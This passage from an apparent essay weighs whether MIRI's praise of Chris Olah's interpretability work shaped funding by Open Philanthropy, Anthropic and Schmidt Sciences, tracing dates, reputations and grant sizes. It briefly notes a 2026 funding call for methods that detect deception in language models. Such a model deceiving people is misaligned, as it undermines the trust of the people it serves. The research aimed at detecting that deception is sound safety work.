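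Tallinn's comment in the last log, a debate between Yudkowsky and Shah, is about the debate itself. He asked them to go back to concrete scenarios, which he had found more useful than the abstract discussion. Yudkowsky did mention a sum of money in that log, but not for interpretability. He and Shah were discussing whether a limited AI could speed up alignment research by helping with literature reviews. Yudkowsky said that if such help were enough to save the world, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on having humans do it. Shah answered that spending $50 million on good assistants didn't seem crazy, but agreed it wasn't the main thing to think about.

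The dialogues also show that Tallinn and Yudkowsky had known each other for years. Tallinn recalled once sending Yudkowsky an excited email after a presentation of his persuaded a well-known AI researcher to take the problem of controlling AI seriously. MIRI may therefore have influenced Tallinn long before 2021. If so, it probably influenced how much he worried about AI in general, and he then supported several responses to the danger, including interpretability.

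### Olah's reputation and Anthropic's own interest

Olah was well known to people who fund AI safety before Yudkowsky called him exceptional. Hubinger had published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in November 2019, and users of the forum LessWrong later voted it one of the best posts of that year. In August 2021 Olah gave a long interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, to the 80,000 Hours podcast, which many of the same donors follow. He explained his basic question in ordinary language: how do these models do things that no human knows how to program directly?

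Of the people connected with MIRI, Hubinger is the most likely to have helped Olah's reputation. His write-up fully explained why interpretability might make AI safer, and it came out two years before Yudkowsky's one-sentence compliment. But Hubinger was reporting Olah's arguments, not MIRI's official view, and any effect his write-up had can't be credited to Soares's and Yudkowsky's later statements.

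Anthropic also had its own reasons to pay for the research. When it announced its first funding round, it listed circuits among its team's earlier research subjects and said it would use the money to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Amodei later described Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding everything inside a network. Anthropic's founders, who included Olah, already believed in this research and did not need MIRI's advice to fund it. The company could also expect some commercial benefit, since understanding its models would help it correct their faults.

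### Whether agreement made interpretability a safe choice

A more modest claim is that MIRI helped make interpretability uncontroversial. People in AI safety disagreed about most research in 2021, and any grant could start an argument about whether the work was useless or even harmful. If both Yudkowsky and Christiano approved of Olah's work, a donor who knew little about neural networks could support it without deciding which of them was right about other questions.

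Funders probably do check whether others object to their grants. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff worried that funding a later request for proposals, on measuring what language models can do, might speed up dangerous AI, and sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people working on AI risk to ask whether the grants would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and most were in favour. A funder that asks such questions may well hesitate if a respected group objects, so MIRI's approval could matter even if nobody mentions it in the grant write-up.

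The dates again make it hard to give MIRI much credit. Christiano had written of a consensus by 5 November 2021, six days before MIRI published the September chat and more than three weeks before Soares's announcement. MIRI's leaders may have contributed to that consensus in private, as Soares implied when he said they had been recommending the research "for years".

MIRI's leaders approved of interpretability research but also predicted that it would fail. A donor who trusted Yudkowsky enough to act on his praise would also have read that Olah would get too little done too late. Some donors would give anyway, while others might fund something with a better chance of success. The statements could therefore have increased or reduced funding, and there is no sign of how often they did either.

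It is unclear what funders would have done if MIRI had opposed interpretability research. Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's donors and would presumably have taken an objection seriously. But it also funded research on human feedback, which Christiano had helped to develop and Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about. More of its recipients worked on that than on interpretability, so it evidently did not require MIRI's approval. At most, MIRI may have removed a possible objection for some smaller donors who paid close attention to its views.

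### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Interpretability still attracted new funding after Soares's warning about publication and Nanda's doubts about reliable detection. In 2025 Open Philanthropy included model transparency in a broader request for proposals on technical safety. The funder would consider anything from practical techniques to new ways of decomposing a whole network, and it noted that real-world uses of interpretability had been limited. Because the request covered many other subjects, its total budget does not show how much interpretability received.

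Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, opened a pilot programme for interpretability research in 2026. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, an AI-generated summary of the call. Applicants anywhere in the world had until 26 May to apply. They could also ask for computing power and help from software engineers, which university researchers often lack.

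Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect deception in language models, make the models more truthful and work in real applications. In his section of the 2021 request, Olah asked above all for networks that people fully understood, which would let them find deception, among other things. The newer call is closer to the narrower methods Nanda's team has adopted.

The largest grant on offer was $1 million, the same as Open Philanthropy's usual limit in 2021. At $250,000 a year per researcher, it would pay four people for one year, or one person for the full three years with $250,000 left over.
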